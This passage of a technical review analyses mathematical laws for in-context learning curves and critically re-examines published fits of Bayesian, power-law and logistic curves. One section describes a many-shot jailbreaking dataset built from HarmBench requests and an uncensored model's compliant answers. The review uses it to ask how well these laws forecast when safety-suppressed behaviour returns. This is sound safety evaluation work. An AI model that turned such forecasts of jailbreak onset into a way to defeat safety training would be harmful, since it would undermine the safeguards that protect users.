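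In the table, both curves are so close to the floor by 64 shots that the difference between them is hard to see. Going from 64 to 256 shots divides the power law's distance from the floor by 16, while the Bayesian distance falls from about 5 × 10^(−11) to about 10^(−47). In the Bayesian example, cutting the competitor's weight from 10% to 0.1% takes about 11 more shots. Under a power law with α = 1, cutting the distance from the floor by the same factor of 100 takes 100 times as many shots in total.

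Bigelow and colleagues use a sigmoid in n^(1−d), whose gap shrinks more slowly than an exponential in n but faster than any power law.

A power law in the data counts against Bayesian updating only if the learner has a short list of tasks. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from a single coin, drawn from a bag of N coins with different biases, and the transformer had to infer from the flips which coin it was seeing. Its loss, the average negative log-likelihood, closely matched that of an ideal Bayesian predictor.

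With three coins, the loss on a fair coin eventually approached its minimum exponentially. As the number of coins grew, the loss averaged over all coins approached its minimum as a power law. In the limit of infinitely many coins, the average loss exceeds its minimum by about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ flips.

A short calculation explains this value. When the coin's bias, p, can be any number in a continuous range, the predictor has to estimate it instead of choosing from a list. After ℓ flips, the variance of the estimate is about p(1 − p)/ℓ. A small error ε in the estimate raises the average negative log-likelihood by about ε²/(2p(1 − p)). Replacing ε² with the variance gives an excess of about 1/(2ℓ), whatever the coin's bias. Doubling the number of flips halves this excess, so a perfect Bayesian learner follows a power law with slope 1.

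This plausibly explains the number sequences of Liu and colleagues. To predict a process that jumps between four states, a model has to estimate the probability of each jump, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues also found that the model's loss curves resembled those of a bigram model, a simple program that estimates these probabilities from the sequence.

Riechers and colleagues found another shape that none of the four curves can produce. When they tested the transformers on a fair coin, the loss rose at first. Whether the first flip lands heads or tails, it makes a biased coin seem more likely, and the predictor needs more flips to correct the mistake. The Bayesian law with identical examples can't produce this rise, because identical examples never mislead the learner in this way.

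Riechers and colleagues point out that continuous variation and nested structure, such as phrases inside phrases, can each produce a power law on their own, and natural language has both. Testing whether a model has adopted one of two personas seems closer to choosing from a short list, so a power law in that test would need another explanation.

### Averages of exponential curves

Averaging is one possible explanation, because a published in-context learning curve usually combines many questions and prompts, and an average of exponential curves need not be exponential.

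Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove a result of this kind for repeated attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − s)^k, which falls exponentially with k. When k is large, the negative logarithm of the probability of at least one success is nearly equal to (1 − s)^k. But s varies between problems, so the average of this quantity over a collection of problems depends on how many have a very small s.

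Suppose that the density of s near zero is approximately A·s^(b−1) for some positive A and b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the negative logarithm of the average success rate then approaches:

A·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers, and here it only contributes a constant. If s is uniformly distributed from zero upwards, b and the slope are both 1. If s never falls below some positive minimum, the average doesn't follow a power law, because the failure rate on even the hardest problems eventually falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k requires this concentration of problems near s = 0.

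The theorem is about attempts, so extending it to shots is an inference that needs an extra assumption. Independent attempts at one problem must give an exponential, but an in-context learning curve for one question approaches its ceiling exponentially only if it follows the Bayesian law with identical examples. The theorem's converse doesn't carry over to shots, because the curve for each question might already be a power law.

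With that assumption, the calculation is similar. If the evidence per shot r varies between questions, with a density of approximately A·r^(b−1) near zero, then averaging e^(−rn) over the questions gives A·Γ(b)·n^(−b) for large n. The competitor's weight depends on n only through the product rn, so a question with half the evidence per shot follows the same curve at half the speed. The slow start of the Bayesian curve therefore changes the constant in front but not the slope.

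Suppose the prior is 1% for every question, as in the worked example, but r is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 0.88, which keeps its mean at 0.44. The table compares the competitor's average weight in this case with its weight when every question has r = 0.44.

| n | Every question has r = 0.44 | r spread evenly from 0 to 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 6 × 10^(−11) | 0.082 |
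| 256 | 10^(−47) | 0.020 |

In the last column, quadrupling the number of shots cuts the weight to a quarter. The average therefore follows a power law with slope 1, even though each question in it follows the Bayesian law. Averaging can also produce the bounded power law. If r follows a gamma distribution with shape α and mean α/n_c, the average of e^(−rn) is exactly (1 + n/n_c)^(−α).

A real test has a finite number of questions, so if the examples give some evidence on every question, one question has the smallest r. Eventually that question accounts for nearly all of the average, and the curve falls exponentially again. A power law fitted to the earlier part of the curve would then overestimate how much of the old behaviour remains in very long prompts.

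The average also hides how the change is distributed across questions. In the example, the competitor's average weight after 64 shots is 8%. The competitor still leads on about 8% of the questions, and the model has switched almost completely on most of the others. A weight of about 8% on every question would give the same average. Plotting a separate curve for each question would distinguish the two cases. If the individual curves approach their ceilings exponentially and only the average follows a power law, averaging is the likely cause. If each question's curve follows a power law, the cause must be how the model uses its examples.

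## Fitting the laws and comparing their errors

The rival curves look so similar that choosing between them requires measured data and a common measure of error. Arora and colleagues fitted the laws to small models trained on artificial text and to seven open language models. When fitted to the whole in-context learning curve, the laws have similar errors. The Bayesian law is better at forecasting a curve from its first few points, but the evidence for this comes only from the artificial text and is weaker in the paper's 2025 revision than in its 2024 versions.

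### Fitting a curve

Fitting a law requires the probability that a model assigns to the demonstrated answer after each number of examples. A single pass over a prompt with 100 examples gives 100 of these probabilities, the first with no preceding examples, the second with one, and so on.

The Bayesian law is awkward to compute as written, because it raises probabilities to the power Kn. If an answer has a probability of 0.1 under some task, 50 full updates give 10^(−50). The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning can't hold a positive value below about 10^(−45), so the computer rounds this to zero. If that happens for every task, the law becomes zero divided by zero. Arora and colleagues therefore store the logarithms of the probabilities and priors, and compute the negative log-likelihood directly:

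NLL(n) = −log Σₘ exp[(Kn + 1)·log Pₘ + log ρₘ] + log Σₘ exp[Kn·log Pₘ + log ρₘ]

The exponentials are still there, but a standard trick keeps them in range. It takes the largest exponent, x_max, out of each sum first:

log Σₘ exp(xₘ) = x_max + log Σₘ exp(xₘ − x_max)

The largest term in the new sum is e^0 = 1, so the sum can't round to zero. This form also gave lower errors than their first implementation. Some fits still failed because a parameter grew without limit, so they kept the parameters stored as logarithms between −20 and 20.

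Fitting a law means finding the parameters that minimise the sum of squared errors. Arora and colleagues first used Adam, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, which takes many small steps guided by the slope of the error. The results were noisy and obviously poor for some of the laws, particularly the logistic curve. They switched to L-BFGS, which also uses its recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take longer, better-aimed steps. They ran it for 100 passes over the full data and kept the lowest-error parameters they found. Replacing squared error with the Huber loss, which gives outliers less influence, made no noticeable difference.

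The change of algorithm matters for the comparison because Adam fitted the logistic curve badly. The poor fit would have made the curve look like a bad law, but it turned out to be the strongest rival. The logistic formula in the paper's appendix on implementation is the one to use when repeating the work. The version in the main text has the opposite sign on its exponent, so with a positive α the negative log-likelihood would rise as examples accumulate.

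### Measuring the error

The measure of fit is NRMSE, the root mean squared error divided by the mean of the observed values:

NRMSE = √[(1/N)·Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] / [(1/N)·Σᵢ yᵢ]

Here yᵢ is an observed probability, ŷᵢ is the law's value at the same point, and N is the number of points. If the observed probabilities average 0.5 and the law's values are typically off by 0.05, the NRMSE is 0.1. Dividing by the mean allows comparison across models and datasets, but it inflates the error when the behaviour is rare. If the mean is only 0.05, the same typical error gives an NRMSE of 1.

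Arora and colleagues compute NRMSE from probabilities rather than negative log-likelihoods. Predicting 0.001 where the model gives 0.01 therefore adds almost nothing to a law's error, although someone who can try repeatedly would need ten times as many attempts at a probability of 0.001 as at 0.01.

NRMSE also indirectly measures how well a law locates the crossing point. Suppose a forecast for the earlier worked example is correct except for its prior, which is 0.1% instead of 1%. Its crossing point is then about 15.7 shots instead of 10.5. This mistake gives an NRMSE of about 0.13 over a curve of 100 shots, but about 0.08 over 250 shots, because the longer curve adds 150 points on the plateau, where the forecast is right.

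The researchers ran a paired t-test on the errors of each pair of laws and counted a difference as significant if the p-value was below 0.05. Because a paired test compares two laws on the same curves, it can detect a very small difference if that difference is consistent. A significant difference may therefore be too small to matter to a forecaster.

### A test with five known tasks

Real language models have no agreed list of tasks, so nobody can check a fitted prior against the truth. Arora and colleagues began with GINC, an artificial dataset that Xie and colleagues created to study in-context learning. Its text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between states an observer can't see. At each step, the probabilities of the next state and of the emitted symbol depend only on the current state. A reader who sees only the symbols has to infer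 which process is producing them.

Arora and colleagues generated a version of the dataset with five hidden Markov models and 50 possible symbols. Each document is 10,240 symbols long and comes from one of the five models, chosen with equal probability. The models are the tasks, so each task has a true prior of 20%.

They trained transformers from scratch on these documents, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The models had 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers (successive stages of processing) and between 8 and 114 million parameters. Only those with at least three layers learned in context. In the November 2024 version of the paper, the average negative log-likelihood per symbol on held-out text fell from 1.85 with two layers to 1.38 with three, then improved only slightly, to 1.33 with sixteen. They left out the two shallowest models when comparing the laws.

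Each test prompt is a series of short sequences from one of the five processes, with a separator between them. The sequences in a prompt all have the same length, either 3, 5, 8 or 10 symbols. Each sequence is one shot, and the measured quantity is the probability that the model gives to the sequence's last symbol. The models can read 1,024 symbols at once, enough for about 256 sequences of three symbols or 93 of ten.

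This is close to the best case for the Bayesian law, because the training text is a mixture of a finite number of tasks and the law uses the correct number. One assumption still fails, since the examples in a prompt vary and the proof of the law covers only identical examples. Xie and colleagues had also found that models trained on this kind of text were sensitive to the order of examples and in some cases did better with no examples than with a few. The Bayesian law can't reproduce either effect, and neither can the rival curves, whose predicted probability never falls as n grows.

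Arora and colleagues fitted three forms of the Bayesian law in November 2024. The untied form has 31 parameters, and the other two reduce this to 16 each. In the scoring-wise form, examples from one task are equally probable under each of the four wrong tasks. In the sampling-wise form, each task gives the same probability to examples from any of the four others. The power law has three parameters per task, or 15 in total. The bounded power law and the logistic curve each have four per task, or 20 in total.

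When fitted to the whole curve, the six laws had nearly the same error. The average NRMSE was 0.0278 for the untied Bayesian law, the bounded power law and the logistic curve, 0.0282 for the power law, 0.0284 for the scoring-wise law and 0.0288 for the sampling-wise law. Arora and colleagues wrote that the untied law "handily" had a significantly lower error than every other law except the logistic curve. That description is generous, because the untied law's lead over the bounded power law is too small to show at four decimal places.

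### Forecasting the rest of the curve

Fitting a law to a whole curve tests how well the law describes the data used to fit it. To test forecasts, Arora and colleagues fitted each law to the start of a curve and measured its error on the rest. The table shows the results from November 2024 as plain means over the five models that learned in context.

| Share of curve used for the fit | Bayesian, scoring-wise | Bayesian, untied | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic |
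|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.073 | 0.149 | 0.095 |
| 10% | 0.041 | 0.157 | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| 20% | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 50% | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The scoring-wise law has the lowest error when the laws are fitted to a short initial part of the curve, but its lead disappears by the time half the curve is available. If a curve fills the model's window, its first 5% contains only about 13 three-symbol examples or 5 ten-symbol examples.

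The main comparison in that version used the first 10%. Its averages are somewhat higher than the plain means (0.0467 for the scoring-wise law and 0.0664 to 0.0668 for the three other laws), so Arora and colleagues must have pooled the results differently. The scoring-wise law has the lowest average error in both cases.

With a 10% start, about four fifths of the scoring-wise Bayesian law's total lead over the power law came from the two shallowest of the five models, which least resemble the models developers care about. The Bayesian law had an error of 0.045 on the three-layer model and 0.050 on the four-layer model, against 0.080 and 0.079 for the power law. On the three deeper models, the gap was between 0.003 and 0.006.

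A plausible reason the Bayesian law does better with so few points is that it fits the five tasks together. The tasks share one set of priors and one learning efficiency, so the early points of each curve help constrain the fits to the others. The bounded power law and the logistic curve have four separate parameters for each task, and a nearly flat start to a curve is compatible with almost any later drop. When more of the curve is available, the data constrain each fit and the shared parameters matter less.

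Deriving a law from Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee good forecasts, though. The untied law follows from the same theorem and also shares its priors across tasks, yet it made the worst forecasts of all from a 10% start. It has 20 probabilities for examples under the wrong task, and the measured curves barely constrain their values.

### What changed in the 2025 revision

Arora and colleagues first posted their paper on 21 October 2024 and had revised it twice by 2 November. The abstract from that period describes the Bayesian laws as able to "exceed or match" existing ones. In the revision of September 2025, the claim is only that the law "matches" them. The new errors on the synthetic test make the reason fairly clear:

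| Law | Error on the whole curve | Error on the rest after fitting the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |

The Bayesian law now has the highest error of the four on whole curves, though the differences are still tiny. The highest and lowest errors differ by 0.0011, about a tenth of a percent of the mean probability. The claim that the Bayesian law can "exceed" the others rested partly on this comparison, and these numbers do not support it.

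The Bayesian law still makes the best forecasts from the first 5%. Its error is about a fifth lower than the power law's and less than half the bounded power law's. The logistic curve fits whole curves best but forecasts worse than the power law, so how well a law fits a complete curve is a poor guide to how well it will forecast.

The Bayesian law's advantage is limited to very short starts. In the revision, the power law is better from a 10% start on the models with 8, 12 and 16 layers, and from 20% the two are about equal. In the November 2024 version, the scoring-wise law was slightly ahead on the same three models with a 10% start. The revised result is therefore narrower than the original, and the main setting, 5%, is the one that most favours the Bayesian law.

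Arora and colleagues changed the models as well as the setting. In the November version they compared models trained for the same number of steps, and in the revision they moved that comparison to an appendix. The laws hadn't changed, so the reversal on the deeper models suggests that a different training run can produce gaps of 0.003 to 0.006. A lead of that size in either direction is therefore weak evidence for choosing one law over another for forecasts.

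### Errors after fine-tuning

To test the laws on suppressed behaviour, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the synthetic models to favour one of the five processes and fitted the laws again, this time only to whole curves. After supervised fine-tuning, the average errors in the November version were 0.0415 for the untied Bayesian law, 0.0419 for the logistic curve, 0.0420 for the bounded power law, 0.0432 for the power law, 0.0448 for the scoring-wise law and 0.0474 for the sampling-wise law.

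Arora and colleagues write that the scoring-wise law did better here than everything except the bounded power law, but in their own results it did worse than all three rivals. Its ranking matters more than the size of the gap would suggest, because they go on to interpret the scoring-wise law's parameters.

The errors of all six laws rise with the amount of fine-tuning. For the eight-layer model, they go from about 0.03 with the least fine-tuning to about 0.11 with the most. At that point the six errors differ by only 0.001, so choosing a different law would barely reduce the error.

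The comparison fails for all but the smallest amount of direct preference optimisation (DPO). With that amount, every law had an error of 0.05 or 0.06. With the larger amounts, the errors ran into the hundreds and thousands, and one reached 8.6 million. NRMSE divides the error by the mean probability of the correct symbol, which collapses towards zero after enough DPO, so even a small miss gives an enormous number. The average errors in the paper's summary, between 0.22 and 0.36, can't be plain means of these results. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that none of the laws describes the curve well after enough DPO.

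### Seven open models

Artificial symbols are very different from natural language, so Arora and colleagues repeated the whole-curve fits on seven instruction-tuned models, all released in 2024. Three were Google Gemma models (two with 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion), and four were Meta Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 405 billion parameters.

The six datasets include CREAK, which contains statements to mark as true or false using common sense, and LogiQA, which contains multiple-choice questions that need logical reasoning. Three others contain yes-or-no personality questions that test for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. For the personality sets, the fit covers prompts that demonstrate the trait and prompts that demonstrate its absence, which gives a prior for each.

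The sixth dataset imitates many-shot jailbreaking. Its requests come from HarmBench, a collection of prompts that safety-trained models should refuse. WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, a model without safety training, wrote the compliant answers, which all had to begin with "Here is how". The measure is the probability of those opening words. This takes much less work than judging complete answers, but it misses compliant answers that begin differently and counts answers that begin this way but then give useless or harmless advice.

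For each pair of model and dataset, Arora and colleagues built 50 prompts and filled the context window with examples, up to about 4,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 8,000 for the Llama models. Many of the models got worse near the end of the window, so they fitted the laws to only the first 90% of each curve. This is a reasonable way to clean the data, but it removes the longest prompts, which would interest a jailbreaker most.

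The first column of errors in the table comes from the paper. The other two columns show the errors separately for the jailbreaking dataset and the other five datasets.

| Law | All six datasets | Jailbreaking dataset | Other five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, untied | 0.1614 | 0.623 | 0.069 |
| Bayesian, sampling-wise | 0.1603 | 0.622 | 0.068 |
| Bayesian, scoring-wise | 0.1628 | 0.622 | 0.071 |
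| Bounded power law | 0.1637 | 0.645 | 0.068 |
| Logistic | 0.1599 | 0.622 | 0.067 |
| Power law | 0.1675 | 0.656 | 0.070 |

Most of the differences between laws are not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues conclude only that the Bayesian laws are no worse than the alternatives. The order in the first column also depends on a single pair of model and dataset. On the jailbreaking data for Gemma 7B, the bounded power law had an error of 0.58 and the power law 0.63, while the other four laws had about 0.42. If those two had matched the logistic curve on that pair, their overall averages would be 0.160 and 0.163, and the scoring-wise law would no longer lead either of them.

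The shape of the curve makes a visible difference only on the personality questions. For Llama 3.1 405B on the psychopathy questions, the power law had an error of 0.018, and the other five laws had 0.009 or 0.010. The power law has no plateau at small n, which seems to have increased its error here. But the bounded power law and the logistic curve did as well as the Bayesian laws, so this is evidence for a curve that levels off at both ends rather than for Bayesian updating in particular.

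On LogiQA, by contrast, all six laws had an error of 0.1278 for Llama 3.1 8B. The errors would match this closely if the examples barely changed the model's answers, because every law can produce a nearly flat line and the error would be scatter around it. Nearly flat curves therefore can't show which law fits best.

### The jailbreaking data

Errors on the jailbreaking dataset were about nine times as large as those on the other five datasets together, and they varied widely between models. For the scoring-wise Bayesian law, the error was 0.19 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 on the 405B Llama, 0.42 on Gemma 7B and 0.55 on the smallest Llama. It was 0.81 on Llama 3.2 3B, 0.83 on Gemma 1.1 2B and 1.21 on Gemma 2B. An error of 1.21 means that the curve typically missed by more than the average of the probabilities it was fitted to.

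Part of this probably comes from the denominator again, since a model that usually refuses gives "Here is how" a low average probability. The six laws have almost the same errors on most of these models, so choosing the wrong law can't explain most of the misfit. The misfit could come from scatter between prompts, which no smooth curve would follow, or from a feature that all six laws lack. For instance, if a model becomes more compliant and then less so as its prompt grows, all six would miss the decline. The average errors don't distinguish between these two explanations, but plots of the residuals (the observed values minus the fitted ones) would.

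Either way, this dataset is the closest to the use that motivates the work. A developer who wanted to know when Gemma 2B starts complying would learn very little from any of these curves, even when fitted to the full data.

### Fitting a curve and predicting one

The paper's experiments support only a weaker version of the claim in its abstract that "in all cases" the Bayesian laws "accurately predict" when examples will bring a suppressed behaviour back. On the real models, Arora and colleagues fitted every law to the whole usable curve, including the part where the behaviour had already returned, so they did not test whether the laws could predict its return from short prompts. In the November version, the forecasts on synthetic data used only models that had not been fine-tuned, so none of them concerned a suppressed behaviour.

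The phrase "in all cases" is also hard to reconcile with other results. No law described the synthetic models after heavy DPO, and an error above 1 on a safety dataset isn't accurate by ordinary standards. Arora and colleagues are more careful in the discussion at the end of the paper, where they write that the Bayesian approach "seems to perform better" at extrapolating from a few shots. That fairly describes the synthetic forecasts from the first 5% of a curve.

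A direct test would be to fit each law to the first 5% or 10% of a jailbreaking curve and compare the forecast crossing point, in shots, with the observed one. This would take little work because the real curves already exist. The test would also need some curves in which the behaviour never returns, because otherwise a law that always forecasts a return would score well.

The near-ties also make these fits weak evidence that a model updates by Bayes' theorem. A more direct test uses a task where an experimenter can calculate what an ideal learner would predict after every example. Gupta, Corona and colleagues did this with flips of biased coins in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. The language models often started from a biased prior, so their first predictions were off, but they then broadly followed Bayesian updates as the flips accumulated. Most of the remaining deviation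 came from the poor priors rather than the updating. Flips in the prompt also affected the models' predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

A coin is much simpler to infer than a persona. Still, if the same holds for personas, a forecaster can't safely guess the prior from how common a behaviour ought to be and would have to estimate it from the model's own answers. That is difficult to do from only the first few shots, because a small prior and weak evidence per shot both produce a curve that has hardly begun to rise.

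## What the fitted parameters mean and when they can be trusted

Each parameter of the two-task law corresponds to a visible feature of a complete in-context learning curve. The final plateau is at P+ and the starting plateau is at P−. The stretch between the plateaus gives the other two parameters. The curve is steepest at the crossing point n*, where it rises by about (P+ − P−)·r/4 per shot. As before, r is the evidence per shot, K·log(P+/P−). Once the slope has given r, the rest follows:

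K = r / log(P+/P−)

ρ+ = 1 / (1 + e^(r·n*))

The curve in the main worked example has plateaus at 0.1 and 0.9. It crosses the midpoint between them at 10.5 shots, where it rises by 0.088 per shot. These four numbers give r = 0.439, K = 0.2 and a prior of 1%, which are the values used to generate the curve.

K is the least reliable of the four fitted parameters, even with a complete curve. Suppose r is 0.439, the upper plateau is 0.9, and the lower plateau is between 0.001 and 0.01. The curves at the two extremes differ by less than one percentage point, but K is 0.065 at one extreme and 0.098 at the other. The evidence per shot is safer to compare between models.

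Swapping the two tasks' parameters, P+ with P− and ρ+ with ρ−, also leaves the law's curve exactly the same, so no amount of data can determine which task is which. Arora and colleagues avoid this in the tied forms of their law by requiring P+ to be larger than P−.

### Curves with one end missing

Many real curves don't show the lower plateau, because the model already gives the demonstrated answer fairly often before the first example. The height at n = 0 is then a mixture:

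p(0) = P− + (P+ − P−)·ρ+

A curve that starts at 0.5 and has a ceiling of 0.9 could come from a P− of 0.1 with a prior of 50%, or from a P− of 0.3 with a prior of one third. If K is 0.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, the two curves never differ by more than about 1.2 percentage points. A fit to noisy data therefore can't show whether the model started with equal weight on two personas or with more weight on one that often gives the answer anyway.

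Bigelow and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the lower plateau is 0 and the upper plateau is 1, so that the height at n = 0 is the prior. This is reasonable for yes-or-no personality questions on which the model ends up almost certain. When the assumption is wrong, the error can be large. The curve in the worked example starts at 0.108, so the assumption would give a prior of 10.8% instead of 1%.

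A better remedy is to measure the missing plateau. If an experimenter fills the prompt with examples of the competing behaviour, the probability of the original answer should fall towards P−. Arora and colleagues already have such data for their personality questions, because some of their prompts demonstrate the absence of a trait.

A missing upper plateau is worse for forecasting. While the demonstrated task still has little weight, the law is approximately:

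p(n) ≈ P− + (P+ − P−)·(ρ+/ρ−)·e^(rn)

The ceiling and the prior appear only as a product, so a low ceiling with a larger prior can give the same curve as a high ceiling with a smaller prior. Over a few shots, a slower exponential added to a lower P− also looks much like a faster one added to a higher P−. The table compares the worked example with two other sets of parameters.

| | Worked example | Slow learner | Low ceiling |
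|---|---|---|---|
| Prior ρ+ | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| P+ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P− | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| K | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.45 |
| Crossing point n* | 10.5 | 19.2 | 6.4 |
| Probability at n = 0 | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.108 |
| n = 2 | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| n = 4 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| n = 5 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.166 |
| n = 10 | 0.460 | 0.244 | 0.271 |
| n = 15 | 0.804 | 0.354 | 0.297 |
| n = 30 | 0.900 | 0.702 | 0.300 |

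For the first five shots, the curves stay within 0.6 percentage points of each other. If the probability varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 50 prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points, more than twice that gap. A developer with these data could not tell whether the behaviour will take over after six examples or nineteen, or whether it will end up in 30% of answers or 90%. Five more shots would distinguish the worked example from the other curves, but the slow-learner and low-ceiling curves would still be less than three points apart.

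K is also hard to estimate from a flat curve, because almost any value fits when the examples barely change the answers. On the logic questions of LogiQA, the fitted K is 1.54 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 0.03 for its base version, but this gap probably reflects the flat curves more than any difference between the two models.

To check whether a fit has this problem, you can fix one parameter at a range of values, refit the others each time and plot the error. If the error hardly changes as the prior goes from 1% to 10%, the data don't determine the prior, and quoting a single best value is misleading.

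### Parameters that no curve shows directly

Of the M² + M parameters in the full law (excluding K), the curves directly show only the M ceilings. Another M² − M are the probabilities of one task's examples under a different task. Arora and colleagues call these latent because they affect only a curve's path to its ceiling.

Tying sets some of the latent probabilities equal. The scoring-wise scheme does this within each row of the table of probabilities, shown here for three tasks:

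| Examples come from | Probability under task 1 | Under task 2 | Under task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | P₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| Task 2 | x₂ | P₂ | x₂ |
| Task 3 | x₃ | x₃ | P₃ |

The sampling-wise scheme makes the off-diagonal entries equal within each column instead. Both schemes leave only M latent probabilities. (The paper's main text seems to describe the column version under the name of the row version, but its appendix and its two-task formula both fit the table above.)

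The two schemes have equally many parameters in total but not for any single curve. In the scoring-wise scheme, the competitors of task 1 all contribute the same power of x₁, and their priors simply add up:

ρ₂·x₁^(Kn) + ρ₃·x₁^(Kn) = (1 − ρ₁)·x₁^(Kn)

In the scoring-wise scheme, each curve follows the two-task law exactly, with all the competitors merged into one. In the sampling-wise scheme, the competitors stay distinct, and a curve can still climb in steps, like the one with the brusque and abusive personas. The scoring-wise scheme is more stable, but its curves can't show these steps.

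The exchange pays off when data are scarce. In the 2025 revision, Arora and colleagues fitted all three forms to the first 5% of each synthetic curve and measured the error on the rest:

| Form of the Bayesian law | Error on the whole curve | Error on the rest after fitting the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Untied | 0.0269 | 0.1820 |
| Sampling-wise | 0.0279 | 0.0603 |
| Scoring-wise | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

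The untied law again fits whole curves well but forecasts badly. The sampling-wise law barely beats the ordinary power law, whose error in the same test was 0.0621. The Bayesian law's forecasting advantage therefore depends a good deal on the tying, a modelling choice that doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem. The assumption behind it is also false in general, since some wrong tasks resemble the right one more than others do, so a scoring-wise P− is best understood as a summary of all the competing tasks.

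### A check against known priors

In the synthetic data, each of the five processes has a true prior of 20%. Arora and colleagues found that the fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform. The priors came closer to uniform as the sequences in the prompt got longer.

This is encouraging, but equal priors are the easiest case. If the five processes are about equally hard to learn, their curves look alike, and any fit that treats them alike must give each a prior near 20% because the priors sum to 1. A fit could pass this test even if it couldn't distinguish a prior of 20% from one of 2%. Training on an unequal mixture, such as one with a process at 1%, would be a much harder test and closer to the case of a suppressed behaviour.

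K also behaved as expected, rising roughly with the length of each example, particularly in the larger models. The experimenter measures only the probability of a sequence's last symbol, but the model can learn from every symbol. For an ideal learner, the evidence per shot is the log likelihood ratio of the whole example, so K is the ratio of the evidence in the whole example to the evidence in its measured part. A ten-symbol sequence has more unmeasured evidence than a three-symbol one. K is also hard to compare between datasets, because it depends on how much of each example the experimenter scores.

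### Whether the model has a prior at all

Arora and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning, because curves with no Bayesian basis fit equally well. They think current models may be unable to do exact Bayesian reasoning over everything in web text, but might still behave in an approximately Bayesian way.

Better evidence comes from testing conditions that any Bayesian learner must satisfy, whatever its prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one called the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, this property requires a model's predictions to stay the same on average after the model adds its own guesses to the data, because those guesses contain no new facts about the world.

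Suppose a Bayesian learner starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After seeing one flip land heads, it predicts heads with probability 2/3. If it then invents the next flip from that prediction, two thirds of the time it invents heads and its prediction rises to 3/4, and one third of the time it invents tails and its prediction falls to 1/2. Its average prediction is still 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

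Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, had them continue the sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian reference model. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they left that range more often. In the main test with numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on made-up patient records written in ordinary language.

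A further test measured uncertainty by how much the continuations differed from each other. If in-context learning is Bayesian, this spread should shrink at a known rate as the prompt grows. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

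That is a fair verdict on exact Bayesian inference, but it is less damaging to the scaling law as an approximation. Falck and colleagues point out that small slips add up along a path: with a 1% chance of a slip at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They designed their checks to tolerate some of this, but an approximately Bayesian model would still produce the pattern seen on the coin data, where short paths passed and long ones failed. Their data were also small and synthetic. In-context learning curves use examples the model didn't write, so a model that drifts when it continues its own text may still respond predictably to a prompt full of demonstrations.

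Later work mostly treats Bayesian behaviour as something models achieve to a degree. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) argues that transformers can learn to predict like Bayesians, but that this depends on their training environment. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to make generation less sensitive to the order of examples and filters out continuations that break the Bayesian assumption. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), which extends the martingale approach, notes that when the martingale property holds, the predictions imply a hidden quantity, like the bias of a coin, that the model is uncertain about. A fitted posterior could then refer to that quantity.

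### Models that forget older examples

A learner can pass the martingale test without being Bayesian, as the coin-flip experiments of Gupta and colleagues help to show. They gave models sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed from 75% to 25% after the first half. The models adapted to the change faster than a Bayesian who assumes a single fixed coin and so counts all the flips equally. Gupta and colleagues matched the models' behaviour by multiplying the weight of all earlier evidence by a decay factor at each new flip, where a factor of 1 means no forgetting.

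The best-fitting factors ran from 0.31 to 0.91. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a factor of 0.88, which gives a total memory worth about eight flips. The instruction-tuned version had a factor of 0.47, or about two flips, so the latest flip alone determines more than half of the prediction. The discount is slight in some of the models, as Gupta and colleagues describe it, but not in this one. Instruction tuning lowered the factor in two of the three pairs they tested and raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 in the third, Mistral 7B, though they write that it generally lowers the factor.

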